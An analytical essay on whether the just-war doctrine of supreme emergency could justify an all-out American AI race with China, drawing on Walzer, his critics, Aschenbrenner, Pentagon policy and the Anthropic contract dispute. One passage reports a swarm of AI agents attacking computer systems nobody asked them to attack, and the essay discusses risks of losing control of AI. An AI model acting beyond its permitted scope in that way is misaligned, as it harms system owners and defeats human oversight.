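Bellamy's most basic objection is one of principle. Walzer writes elsewhere that we should treat life and liberty as "something like absolute values", and that a legitimate act of war violates nobody's rights. But if a government may kill civilians once its own community is in enough danger, their immunity depends on events they do not control. Bellamy fears that immunity would become a privilege that an enemy army grants when it can do so without too much risk. Colaner, in *How Just War Theory May Survive Without the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, finds the advice paradoxical because the theory forbids attacks on civilians in all cases and then permits them in some.

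Defenders usually give Walzer's own reply, that people can keep a right even when someone is justified in violating it. Primoratz reaches a similar result without the paradox of an act that is both right and wrong. On his account, when two moral requirements conflict, a leader should follow the weightier one, and the other remains a reason for regret. Giving weight to consequences does not make this view utilitarian, because utilitarians hold that only consequences matter.

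*Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund, 2011) also defends Walzer against the charge of inconsistency. Lund calls the doctrine morally troubling but "tightly cabined", and argues that it fits Walzer's pluralism about ethics, the value he places on political community, and his doubt that abstract philosophy can settle urgent political questions. An absolutist could grant that Walzer is consistent and still think he is wrong.

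Toner takes the absolutist position. He accepts that rejecting the exemption may mean letting disaster happen, but argues that we and our world will perish eventually anyway, so we should "let justice be done while we live". Benbaji (2010) replies in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption* that Toner treats conquest by a murderous regime as if it were a natural disaster. Its victims would suffer a terrible injustice as well as an early death, so a leader does not ensure that justice is done by refusing to act.

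Anyone who accepts that rights can give way must explain why they do so only in the most extreme cases. In *Supreme Emergencies and the Continuum Problem* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Statman points out that wars do not divide neatly into emergencies and supreme emergencies. If a group may kill thousands of civilians to save itself from wholesale massacre, it seems that another group may kill several hundred to save itself from a less murderous campaign. Repeating this step for smaller and smaller threats would leave civilians with little protection in ordinary wars.

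Statman thinks the most promising answer is a contractarian view, which treats the rules of war as a kind of agreement. The parties might have good reason to accept one narrow exception and refuse a sliding scale, which would invite constant abuse. But Statman is not sure that this answer works, and Benbaji acknowledges the same difficulty for his own defence of the doctrine. This objection is probably the hardest for people who believe in both strong rights and emergency exceptions.

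An absolutist about killing civilians might still accept breaking a treaty or a statute to save a country. So even if Toner is entirely right, his argument rules out emergency reasoning only when it is used to override rights as basic as the right of innocent people not to be killed.

### Why should these people be the ones to die?

Walzer's argument is usually read as an appeal to the lesser evil, in which a government kills some innocent people to prevent something worse. Statman argued in an earlier article that this cannot explain what supporters of the exemption believe. Benbaji illustrates the point with a small, decent community that a large, aggressive state is about to exterminate. The community can save itself only with weapons of mass destruction, which would kill more innocent people than they saved. Supporters usually think the community is permitted to use them, although doing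 so would not be the lesser evil by a simple count of lives.

Self-defence seems to explain this better, since someone may kill ten murderous attackers to save one life. It also explains why it would be wrong for the United States to divert an asteroid from New York to Libya, since the Libyans would be bystanders. But people lose their protection against defensive killing only if they bear some responsibility for the threat. A German street cleaner in 1940 may have borne none, and a small child bore none. Statman concludes that the exemption has no moral basis, or at least none in established moral theories. The objection would apply to almost any future attack on civilians, because every population includes children.

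Benbaji tries to rescue the lesser-evil argument by changing how we measure evil. He holds that killing people in the belief that they have no moral worth is worse than ordinary murder, because it denies their humanity. The Nazis built a plan for world domination on that belief. On his view, a small community may kill a larger number of people to stop such a regime, since it does not treat the people it kills as worthless. The United States may not kill Libyans to avoid an asteroid, however, because an asteroid does not dehumanise anyone.

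But Benbaji also says that officials could subject an innocent scientist to a dehumanising interrogation if this were the only way to prevent an accidental nuclear catastrophe. He therefore accepts that enough deaths can outweigh even dehumanisation. That makes it unclear why a large enough asteroid could never justify killing bystanders, or why the number of people killed by the small community should matter so little.

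### Does it matter whether a government intends the deaths?

Walzer reserves supreme emergency for cases in which a state kills innocent people intentionally. Neu (2014) disagrees in *The supreme emergency of war*. He argues that leaders already face a supreme emergency when they have moral reasons to do something they know will kill innocent people, even if they do not intend those deaths. He concludes that if supreme emergencies exist as Walzer describes them, every situation in which a state could justifiably wage war is one. Neu takes no position on whether war can ever be justified.

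Bellamy's alternative depends heavily on the distinction between intended and unintended deaths, which Neu rejects. Bellamy would never let a state aim at civilians, but in an emergency he would let it cause many more unintended deaths. Pilots could fly higher to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and commanders could send more bombers to make up for the lost accuracy. Soldiers who were unsure whether someone was a combatant could assume so. Bellamy would even consider using small nuclear weapons against concentrations of enemy troops. He thinks fewer civilians would die under his rules than under Walzer's, but admits that he cannot prove it.

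Benbaji gives one reason to keep the distinction. Criminal law usually punishes intentional killing more severely than reckless killing, and he suggests that this is because intentional killing shows the victim greater disrespect. He does not defend this assumption, and he notes that many philosophers are sceptical of it. Even if he is right, a government may still need more than an ordinary reason to cause deaths it foresees.

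Neu's objection leaves the principle intact but greatly expands the range of acts that need an emergency to justify them. This matters for an AI race because officials who skipped safety tests would knowingly expose people to danger, though without trying to harm them. If Neu is right, they would still need an emergency to justify doing so, despite their good intentions.

### An excuse instead of a justification

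The philosopher Brian Orend, who has written a book on Walzer's ethics of war, rejects the claim that the forbidden act is right. He argues that in a supreme emergency, a government must either kill innocent people or fail to protect its own people from massacre. He calls this a moral tragedy because both options are wrong. In his view, leaders who kill to save their country still do wrong, but extreme duress may excuse them.

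He compares them to a man who grabs a bystander as a shield against a murderer. At first we may call the man a coward, but we might excuse him if terror had left him unable to think. Orend believes that a threatened country will likewise do whatever it can to survive. He therefore offers five practical rules, which require leaders to:

- treat the act as a last resort
- announce publicly what they intend to do
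- appeal for international help
- aim only at survival
- have a reasonable chance of success

The comparison with a terrified man does not fit how governments make decisions. Primoratz points out that political and military committees usually discuss such plans at length, and that the records of the British bombing show careful deliberation. Colleagues would exclude a minister who behaved like a frightened animal. Sandin adds that fear might lead individual officials to flee the country instead of saving it.

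Sandin also doubts that Orend's rules are merely practical. A state facing almost certain destruction would have a practical reason to try even a measure with a tiny chance of success. The rule against such measures makes sense mainly because they would harm other people for almost no benefit, which is a moral reason. In *Moral Tragedies, Supreme Emergencies and National-Defence* (2006), Statman likewise finds the appeal to tragedy attractive but concludes that it fails to permit otherwise forbidden acts of defence. Duress is an even weaker excuse for a policy that officials plan, fund and carry out over several years.

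## Who says the AI race is an emergency, and what do they want set aside?

The fullest case for treating the AI race as a matter of survival is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He had worked on aligning superintelligence at OpenAI. American officials have since used similar language, though they rarely explain their reasons at such length.

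### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of the 2024 essays, Aschenbrenner compares the effect of superintelligence to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

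Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year of lead would be worth more than ten years of ordinary progress, so two or three years would match the coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if an intelligence explosion happened quickly. He expects the leader to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

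Aschenbrenner believed China could catch up by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. A dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with machines that never disobey, which would remove the usual ways dictatorships end. He therefore writes that "the free world's very survival" is at stake. He admits that he does not know what China's leaders intend and that they might leave other countries alone.

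Kannegieter (2024) objects that Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI as soon as 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. The forecast matters because without it the danger might be grave but not close.

In *IV. The Project*, another essay in the series, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. He compares an intelligence explosion to fighting a war and expects ordinary regulation to be too slow for it. He also calls a safety treaty with China "fanciful", because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive lead within months.

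Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction, not a recommendation, but he also recommends the project when he calls it the only sane option. He would not bypass Congress, which he expects to fund the project and act as a check on it.

He also doesn't want speed regardless of the risk. He imagines officials who see ambiguous warning signs in their latest system and consider delaying the next one by three months, just as they learn that China has stolen a copy and is racing ahead. To avoid that choice, he wants a lead of about two years, so that the United States could use part of it for safety, for example by pausing for six months. He thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin for this. Even if the American lead on public models is eight months, the top of the usual range of estimates, a six-month pause would reduce it to two.

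### From the Manhattan Project to the Genesis Mission

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The commission also wanted the executive branch to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others.

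The commissioners define AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which makes it close to superintelligence. Their recommendation on AGI includes no safety condition and nothing about keeping such a system under control, although later in the same list they ask for a review of space regulations so that companies can innovate quickly "while maintaining safety as a top priority".

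The commissioners did not propose breaking any law, since Congress would have to authorise the program. One of them, Michael Kuiken, told Axios in *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. He said the commission had largely left the method to the executive branch. Kuiken is now the commission's vice-chair. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control AI technology from chips to trained models.

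In his executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (24 November 2025), President Trump wrote that America was in a race for global technology dominance and needed an effort similar in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. But the program he ordered is much more modest than a race to AGI, which the order never mentions. The Department of Energy is to combine government supercomputers, scientific data and AI agents on one platform and use it on at least 20 problems in fields such as nuclear fusion and biotechnology.

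The order waives no safety rule. Officials must follow the law, protect sensitive data and work within the budgets Congress approves. Trump also asked them to look for opportunities to collaborate with scientists abroad. He did not declare an emergency in the order, although President Biden had declared one in August 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and other technologies.

### The Pentagon's memorandum

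The language became much more warlike when the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum dated 9 January 2026. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, told commanders and senior officials that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". He launched seven projects, including one to develop AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. He required monthly reports on how fast each project is moving.

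Hegseth also told officials to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment or give evidence for the comparison. He was mainly concerned with how quickly the armed forces adopt models that companies have already released, so he was not judging the risk of losing control of superintelligence.

Even for today's models, though, whether slow adoption is the greater risk must depend on the task. It may well be when an AI system is ordering spare parts, since a misread instruction may only cause a delay of a few days. But if the system is helping to choose targets, the same mistake may kill people whom another month of testing would have saved. An official who has to accept Hegseth's comparison in advance has little reason to ask what the system will be used for.

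Hegseth's standard is also much easier to meet than supreme emergency. A modest military disadvantage could justify accepting a slightly smaller risk from misalignment. This is an ordinary weighing of risks, and it could favour speed even if nobody's survival were in doubt.

Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth told officials to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". The blockers he lists include rules on data sharing, security authorisations for software, and testing and certification. He ordered the creation of a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements". The board can therefore drop a test that only the department's own rules require, but not one that Congress requires. It can refer obstacles to more senior officials, but they have no general power to set aside a statute either.

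Hegseth used harsher words in a speech at the rocket company SpaceX that month. According to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he promised a "wartime approach" to people and policies that block progress, and said the department was "blowing up these barriers". But he also said the department would use AI securely and within the laws that govern its activities, so he was not claiming that wartime urgency gave it a right to break the law.

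Hegseth did not say when officials should stop weighing risks as if at war. Walzer's supreme emergency lasted only about two years, but Hegseth expects the AI race to continue for the foreseeable future, so officials who follow him would weigh risks this way for just as long.

A team of Harvard students gave the best defence of his comparison in a debate described in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*. They argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk, so adopting an imperfect strategy now is better than waiting for a perfect one. Their opponents replied that speed alone does not produce security, because more capable models can also help people without expert knowledge carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. The first team's argument is persuasive only if the strategy's flaws are tolerable, and the two teams disagreed about that.

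### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth also wanted to remove limits set by AI suppliers. His memorandum gave officials 180 days, until early July, to start putting "any lawful use" terms into the department's contracts for AI services. A supplier that accepted these terms could not forbid a military use that the law allows.

Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using its model in lethal autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance, and the company refused to drop either limit. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. The two sides went to court.

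Trump extended the Pentagon's approach to other national security agencies on 5 June 2026, when he signed the directive NSPM-11. Agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. A company may not disable or substantially change a model in service without the government's knowledge and approval. Trump also addressed the two uses in dispute, prohibiting unlawful domestic surveillance and giving the Pentagon 90 days to revise its policy on autonomous weapons. As of June, the legal dispute with Anthropic was continuing.

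The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that it should decide, since commanders answer to an elected president and a company's executives answer to its owners. Participants in the Harvard debate pointed out that the makers of artillery and rifles have no veto over their use. Anthropic's position is stronger if the law has not caught up with the technology, because "any lawful use" would then permit uses that legislators have never considered. Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits and write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law.

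The dispute is hard to reconcile with the idea that every month of the race is vital. Horowitz asks how the United States will benefit from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. If the government thought a few months might decide the nation's fate, it would have a strong reason to accept two restrictions and keep the supplier. The Pentagon could reply that a supplier that can refuse in the middle of a war is itself a danger.

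The Pentagon objected to a company imposing limits that the law does not contain, but it did not ask for permission to break the law. NSPM-11 is more careful about safety than Hegseth's memorandum. Nguyen reads it as requiring both speed and safeguards, with tests before a system enters service and monitoring afterwards. Horowitz finds that NSPM-11 mostly continues Biden's policy, but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out.

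### Trump's statements in 2026

Trump has resisted safeguards that might slow American companies, though he has accepted some voluntary ones. On 21 May 2026 he cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI oversight, saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Less than two weeks later he signed another version. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the signed version lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, if their developers agree.

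Trump made his clearest statements on the race in September. On 12 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind said they supported a coordinated slowdown. A researcher had just left Anthropic with a public warning that AI could grow out of control and end the world. Trump responded the next day by blaming "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" and repeating that "whoever wins AI wins" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*).

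Trump accepted that AI needs some regulation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), but he gave no details and said that winning the AI race would help to address the risks. *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026) quotes a social media post in which he went further, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president and arguing that China would gain most from a slowdown. Later that month he signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies.

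These statements support racing, but they do not describe a supreme emergency, in which a leader would admit that the forbidden act is terrible. Trump denies that the disasters will happen, so he sees little to regret in moving fast. In the same September post, which Rendall and colleagues also quote, he wrote that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. If he is right on both points, the country does not need an emergency exemption.

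### A grave danger without an all-out race

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears a Chinese lead but opposes an all-out race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that if companies like his do not build advanced AI, they may leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. But he also calls building it too fast reckless, and argues that companies must now improve their models more slowly.

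Two developments changed Amodei's mind about the pace of AI development. AI has advanced much faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Then a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce such risks, and that the United States could keep its lead under his plan for "pacing" development. Amodei has a commercial interest here, since a slowdown that also binds his competitors would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone.

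Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also responded to a danger from American AI. After Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos in April 2026, he and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks. They warned that the model seemed able to find security flaws in the world's software. A lead over China does not protect a bank from a criminal who uses an American model.

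Amodei and supporters of an all-out race therefore disagree about how bad a Chinese lead would be, whether the United States must go at full speed to prevent one, and whether doing so would create a danger of similar size. Aschenbrenner agrees with Trump that the United States needs to win, but he shares Amodei's view that a close race is dangerous. He warns that a narrow victory over China would probably be pyrrhic, because the struggle would have brought the world close to destroying itself.

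### The argument in premises

The phrase "supreme emergency" does not appear in the commission's recommendation, the Genesis order or Hegseth's memorandum. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner comes close when he writes of "the most extraordinary national security exigency". He also opens an essay with a quotation from Churchill, but it comes from a 1924 article about future weapons, not from the memorandum on Norway. The reconstruction below adds Walzer's doctrine to claims that various people make about AI:

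1. AI far more powerful than today's may arrive within a few years.
2. The first state to control it would gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. If that state were China, whole peoples would face something as bad as massacre or enslavement.
4. China is so close to getting there first that the United States cannot afford to slow down.
5. An all-out race would probably prevent a Chinese victory, and no less harmful policy would.
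6. The dangers of racing, including loss of control, are much smaller than the danger it would avert.
7. A state may override moral and legal limits to avert a danger that is this grave and this close, if it has no less harmful way to do so.

Conclusion: The United States may run an all-out AI race, even where this means overriding those limits.

The table shows how far each speaker accepts the premises. "In part" means that the speaker makes a weaker or narrower claim.

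| Premise | Aschenbrenner | Commission | Hegseth | Trump | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful AI soon | Yes | Not stated | In part | Not stated | Yes |
| 2. Decisive advantage | Yes | In part | In part | Yes | Not stated |
| 3. Grave danger | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | In part |
| 4. No time to slow down | In part | Not stated | In part | In part | No |
| 5. Only a race will work | In part | In part | In part | In part | No |
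| 6. Racing is less dangerous | No | Not stated | In part | Yes | No |
| 7. Limits may give way | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Some of these entries are debatable. The table counts Trump's "Whoever wins AI wins" as a claim about world domination, but it could be only about economic success. Hegseth accepts the sixth premise only for military use of AI. He and Trump say the United States is ahead, so they accept the fourth premise only in the sense that slowing down would put that lead at risk.

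Nobody in the table accepts the whole argument. Aschenbrenner gives the most detailed account of what a Chinese victory would mean, but he thinks a close race might be just as disastrous. Trump and Hegseth are much less worried about moving fast, but neither explains why a Chinese lead would be comparable to massacre or enslavement. To justify an all-out race with this argument, an advocate has to combine Aschenbrenner's view of China with Trump's view of the risks of AI.

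Supporters of racing must either show that racing would not violate the rights of people whom an unsafe system might kill or defend something like the missing seventh premise. They could reply that they have nothing to override, because Congress and the agencies can lawfully remove most of the legal limits. But removing those limits would not settle the moral claims of the people put at risk.

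## Can a doctrine made for war justify a peacetime technology program?

Walzer wrote about a country at war that was deciding whether to attack enemy civilians. A government that drops safety limits on its AI program is not at war. It endangers its own citizens and people in neutral countries without trying to kill them, and it commits itself to years of work. The lack of intent to kill makes an override easier to justify, but the other differences mostly make it harder.

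### No war is under way

The United States and China compete over AI, but their leaders also talk about it. Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. According to *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026), he and Trump planned to meet again at a November summit in Shenzhen, where observers expected them to continue their talks on AI. Diplomacy of this kind is possible in peacetime, which makes it harder to argue that breaking a limit is the last resort. Officials in peacetime also have less evidence of what a rival would do. By the summer of 1940 Germany had shown what it would do to its neighbours, whereas American officials have to guess what China would do with superintelligence.

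Supporters of racing could reply that a rival with a decisive strategic advantage might end a country's independence without a war. If so, a government that waited for war before acting would be too late to prevent this.

Sandin's paper helps to test this reply because his example has no enemy. He imagines poor farmers who live so close to their pigs and ducks that a deadly new flu virus is emerging among them. They know nothing about it, and there is no time to explain. A distant community can avoid being nearly wiped out only by forcibly isolating the farmers or making them take drugs with sometimes lethal side effects. Sandin concludes that Walzer's doctrine could stretch to cover this case, since a disease or an asteroid can destroy a community as thoroughly as an army can. But he doubts that the doctrine is defensible, with or without an enemy.

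If the doctrine does not require an aggressor, it can also be used to argue against racing. Losing control of AI would be a disaster without a human enemy, and a government that feared it more than a Chinese victory could claim a supreme emergency and, for example, seize data centres without legal authority to stop AI development. A supporter of racing could avoid this result by insisting on an aggressor, but would then need good evidence that China intends something terrible.

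### Who bears the danger

Britain bombed the country that threatened it. Even in Sandin's example, the other community harms the farmers the virus comes from. An unsafe American AI system, by contrast, might kill Americans, or people in countries that have nothing to do with the race.

Governments have some authority to accept risks on their citizens' behalf. A government may allow a chemical plant near a town after a public inquiry, even if some residents object. American citizens would also benefit if the AI program protected them from China, so the risk to them is easier to justify than a similar risk to foreigners. But this authority depends on citizens being able to learn about the danger and vote out the people who accepted it, which they couldn't do if the program were secret.

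The risk to neutral countries is harder to justify, because their people have no vote on the program. An American official could argue, as Churchill did about Norway, that Bolivia would be worse off if the other side won. Even if that is true, it does not mean Bolivia has consented, and Bolivians would keep their rights, as Walzer's Norwegians did.

### Risk instead of intended killing

People expose one another to risks all the time. A careful driver might still kill a pedestrian, but we accept driving because the risk is small, most people benefit from the roads, and an injured person can claim compensation. A government that skips a safety test also imposes a risk, but it does not want anyone to die. Deliberately killing civilians is among the hardest acts to justify, so a danger too small to justify that might still justify putting people at risk.

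How wrong it is to impose a risk of death on people depends on the size of the risk. In a world of roughly 8.2 billion people, a program with a one in 27,000 chance of killing everyone would cause about 300,000 deaths on average, as many as Walzer attributes to the British bombing of Germany. This comparison leaves out intention, which many people think matters a great deal, but it shows that even a very small chance of extinction is serious to impose on others. The usual reasons for accepting risk are also missing here, because a Bolivian farmer does not expose Americans to any similar danger and nobody would be left to pay compensation.

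Walzer discusses a related problem in his 2006 preface, on the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He thinks the most plausible argument for the invasion was that containing Saddam Hussein was costly and could not continue forever, so a war might do less harm overall. But this argument worked only if one was optimistic about how much harm the war would do, and Walzer holds that leaders are not morally allowed such optimism when they impose the risks on others. By the same reasoning, officials should not assume that alignment will be easy.

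### A program that lasts for years

The bombing of Germany also lasted for years, but Churchill could have stopped it on any night by not sending bombers. An AI program would be harder to stop, because ending it would mean abandoning data centres and breaking contracts.

A long program gives legislators time to examine the evidence, so leaders can more easily meet their duty to study the case. But it gives the government time to develop less harmful options too. A government that has not done so after several years can hardly say it had no choice.

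Bass (2020), in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, considers whether an emergency can justify a program of this kind, the acquisition of nuclear weapons. He examines six common arguments for acquiring them and finds self-defence and supreme emergency the most convincing, though most states that use these arguments do not satisfy their limits. In his view, the least objectionable case would be a state that:

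- faces a radical enemy whose victory would destroy liberal norms
- has tried all reasonable diplomatic and conventional military options
- answers to its own people, and so has a strong reason to avoid their annihilation
- does not use the weapons for blackmail or to increase its own power
- does not help other states acquire them, and avoids weapons that make war more likely
- works to resolve its conflicts so that it can disarm quickly

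Bass also holds that such a state has duties to the rest of humanity. An all-out AI race would be hard to reconcile with these conditions. A state that puts speed first has little reason to try diplomacy properly, and one that wants to dominate its rivals is seeking more than self-defence.

### Walzer on nuclear deterrence

Walzer applied supreme emergency to a peacetime policy. In his chapter on nuclear deterrence, he considers a state that threatens to destroy an enemy's cities if the enemy destroys its own. Carrying out this threat would be mass murder, and it would be pointless because the threat would already have failed to prevent the attack. But making the threat might still be permissible.

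The theologian Paul Ramsey compared deterrence to tying a baby to the front bumper of every car so that people drive carefully. Walzer thinks this comparison misses that deterrence does not confine or injure the people it threatens, who go on living normal lives. He instead compares deterrence to a state that tries to prevent murder by threatening to kill every murderer's family and friends. We would condemn the officials even if they never killed anyone, because they had committed themselves to murder in certain circumstances. Walzer thinks deterrence is wrong for the same reason.

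Walzer nevertheless accepts nuclear deterrence, because a state without nuclear weapons might have to submit to an enemy that has them, or might be destroyed. In an ordinary war, a country that obeys the rules may be at a disadvantage, but it can usually make up for this in other ways. Against an enemy willing to use nuclear weapons, he thinks the disadvantage is absolute, because self-defence is impossible. Both countries would be better off disarming, but neither can bring that about alone. "Supreme emergency has become a permanent condition," he writes, and the threat to retaliate seems defensible compared with the war it is meant to prevent.

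Supporters of an emergency AI program can find their best argument from Walzer's work in his chapter on deterrence. He writes that it is intolerable for advances in technology to put any nation at the mercy of a threatening great power. Aschenbrenner's fear is very close to this. Walzer also sets a lower standard for deterrence than for bombing cities. A state may use deterrence to protect its independence without showing that its enemy is as evil as Nazi Germany.

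But the lower standard applies to a threat, and leaders can decide not to carry out a threat. Walzer calls deterrence a kind of bluff, and quotes the diplomat George Kennan, who would not have wanted to retaliate against enemy cities even after a nuclear attack. Officials who lose control of an AI system have no such choice, because the system is already doing something they never ordered. In this respect an unsafe AI program is more dangerous than a deterrent threat, even though the officials behind it don't intend to murder anyone.

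Deterrence also aims at a balance between rivals. If no nation should be at another's mercy, Walzer's argument could support a program that prevents China from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, but not one that gives the same advantage to the United States. Supporters of racing may reply that a balance is impossible because whoever gets superintelligence first will win. In that case they need a different argument, since Walzer was defending a balance.

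### Can an emergency be permanent?

A permanent emergency sounds like a contradiction, because the supreme emergency exemption was meant to be rare. Hendrickson notes in *In Defense of Realism* that Walzer reluctantly approved of deterrence at a time when it seemed likely to last indefinitely. A state that has lived with a danger for decades has had time to look for a way out of it.

Walzer can answer part of this objection, because a danger can stay close for a long time. A missile that takes half an hour to arrive is as close in the fortieth year as in the first. Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, compares relying on deterrence to walking across thin ice, where having come a long way without falling through does not prove that the ice will hold.

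Walzer also limits the permission. At the end of the chapter he says that deterrence may be necessary "for the moment", and that supreme emergency "is never a stable position". A state must take opportunities to escape from it, even risky ones. This duty removes the contradiction, because the state may never treat its response as normal, even if the danger lasts a long time.

States have not done well at ending their reliance on nuclear weapons. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops accepted nuclear deterrence only as a "transitional strategy" on the way to disarmament. Forty years later, Sagan counted nine states with nuclear weapons. Bass observes that many people now regard these profoundly abnormal weapons as a normal part of international politics.

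Sagan argues that technology has also created alternatives that governments have been slow to use. Missiles and bombs are now far more accurate than they were in the Cold War, and some nuclear warheads are much less powerful. He therefore proposes that governments threaten an enemy's armed forces and leaders instead of its cities, and use conventional weapons wherever they would work. He admits that leaders who feared a sudden attack on themselves might be tempted to strike first. A government that regarded threats against cities as permanently necessary would have no reason to consider his plan, whether or not it is wise.

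A government that used Walzer's argument to defend an AI program would have the same duty to look for a way out. Hegseth gave officials no such task in his Pentagon memorandum.

### When does waiving a safety rule need an emergency?

Officials can justify waiving some safety rules without an emergency. Suppose an agency requires developers to repeat a two-week test after every minor update, and the test has found nothing in 200 updates. An official can reasonably decide that the test isn't worth the delay. Calling the race with China an emergency doesn't strengthen this reasoning, but it does put pressure on anyone who disagrees.

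Now suppose the rule requires developers to test whether a new model would help an amateur create a deadly virus. The test protects people's moral right not to be put in such danger, so an official can't justify waiving it just to save time. If the official claims a supreme emergency, all the doctrine's conditions apply. Among other things, waiving the test must be a last resort, and the official must admit the wrong afterwards.

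The official therefore doesn't need to claim an emergency if the rule is open to an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits, and will find one very hard to prove if the rule protects a basic right. Primoratz describes a similar dilemma over civilian immunity. If immunity rests only on its good consequences, it is too weak, and if it is a right, overriding it requires a very weighty reason. Sandin adds that people who judge acts only by their consequences never need a special permission for emergencies, because they choose the act with the best results.

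Many rules partly protect rights and partly serve convenience. The virus test protects a right, but its length may be a matter of convenience, so an official might shorten it from 30 days to 20 if the extra days rarely reveal anything. An official may also face an emergency in the everyday sense, which requires no claim about national survival. For example, if developers need to fix a security flaw within hours, the agency may have to approve the fix before it can consult the public.

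A more serious objection is that rights vary in strength. A right not to face a one in a million risk of death may give way to reasons much weaker than the survival of a people. This is probably correct, and it means that some waivers require more than an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits but less than a supreme emergency. The official must still estimate the risk before deciding how strong the reasons need to be. An appeal to emergency cannot replace that estimate, especially if the official is waiving the rule that requires the test.

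### The Manhattan Project analogy

Officials who compare AI development to the Manhattan Project are comparing a peacetime program with one that was part of the war against Nazi Germany. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that people have likened AI to more than fifty things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but that the comparison with nuclear weapons seems to have prevailed. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

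Gibbons thinks that analysts comparing AI to nuclear weapons have neglected who controls the technology, how nuclear safety differs from AI safety, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project. She points out that an American president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, while the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. She uses the comparison to warn about giving one person so much power. But a nuclear weapon does its damage directly, while a released model may do harm later, when other people use it for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. She concludes that the US government needs time to deal with such threats, which is the opposite of what most people who invoke the Manhattan Project want.

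Her comparison also raises a problem for the supreme emergency argument, because Walzer's permission applies only to people who hold political office. A company's chief executive holds no such office, so even a real emergency would not give them the authority to decide which safety limits to break.

The historian Adam Tooze objects that the analogy is too comforting. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people choose historical comparisons with reassuring endings, talking about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima, and so underestimate both the danger of AI and how new the situation is. He adds in a *Financial Times* column on the same subject that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation, and that the nuclear arms race began to threaten humanity only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. Sandin mentions that the scientists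 considered whether an atomic bomb might set off a chain reaction in the whole atmosphere, but their calculations ruled it out. AI developers have no comparable calculation that rules out loss of control.

Tooze thinks the most important difference is economic. The Manhattan Project was a government program, whereas private companies are building advanced AI and their owners have large conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risks and called for a slower pace, people immediately suspected them of trying to protect their market position. Tooze also repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

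Defenders of the analogy can reply that they are comparing only the scale and urgency of the effort, and that the government could take over the work, as Aschenbrenner expects. Conflicts of interest still matter to Walzer's requirement that leaders keep self-interest out of their judgement of the danger, because the government depends on AI companies for much of what it knows about the technology. These conflicts do not show that warnings about China or AI are false.

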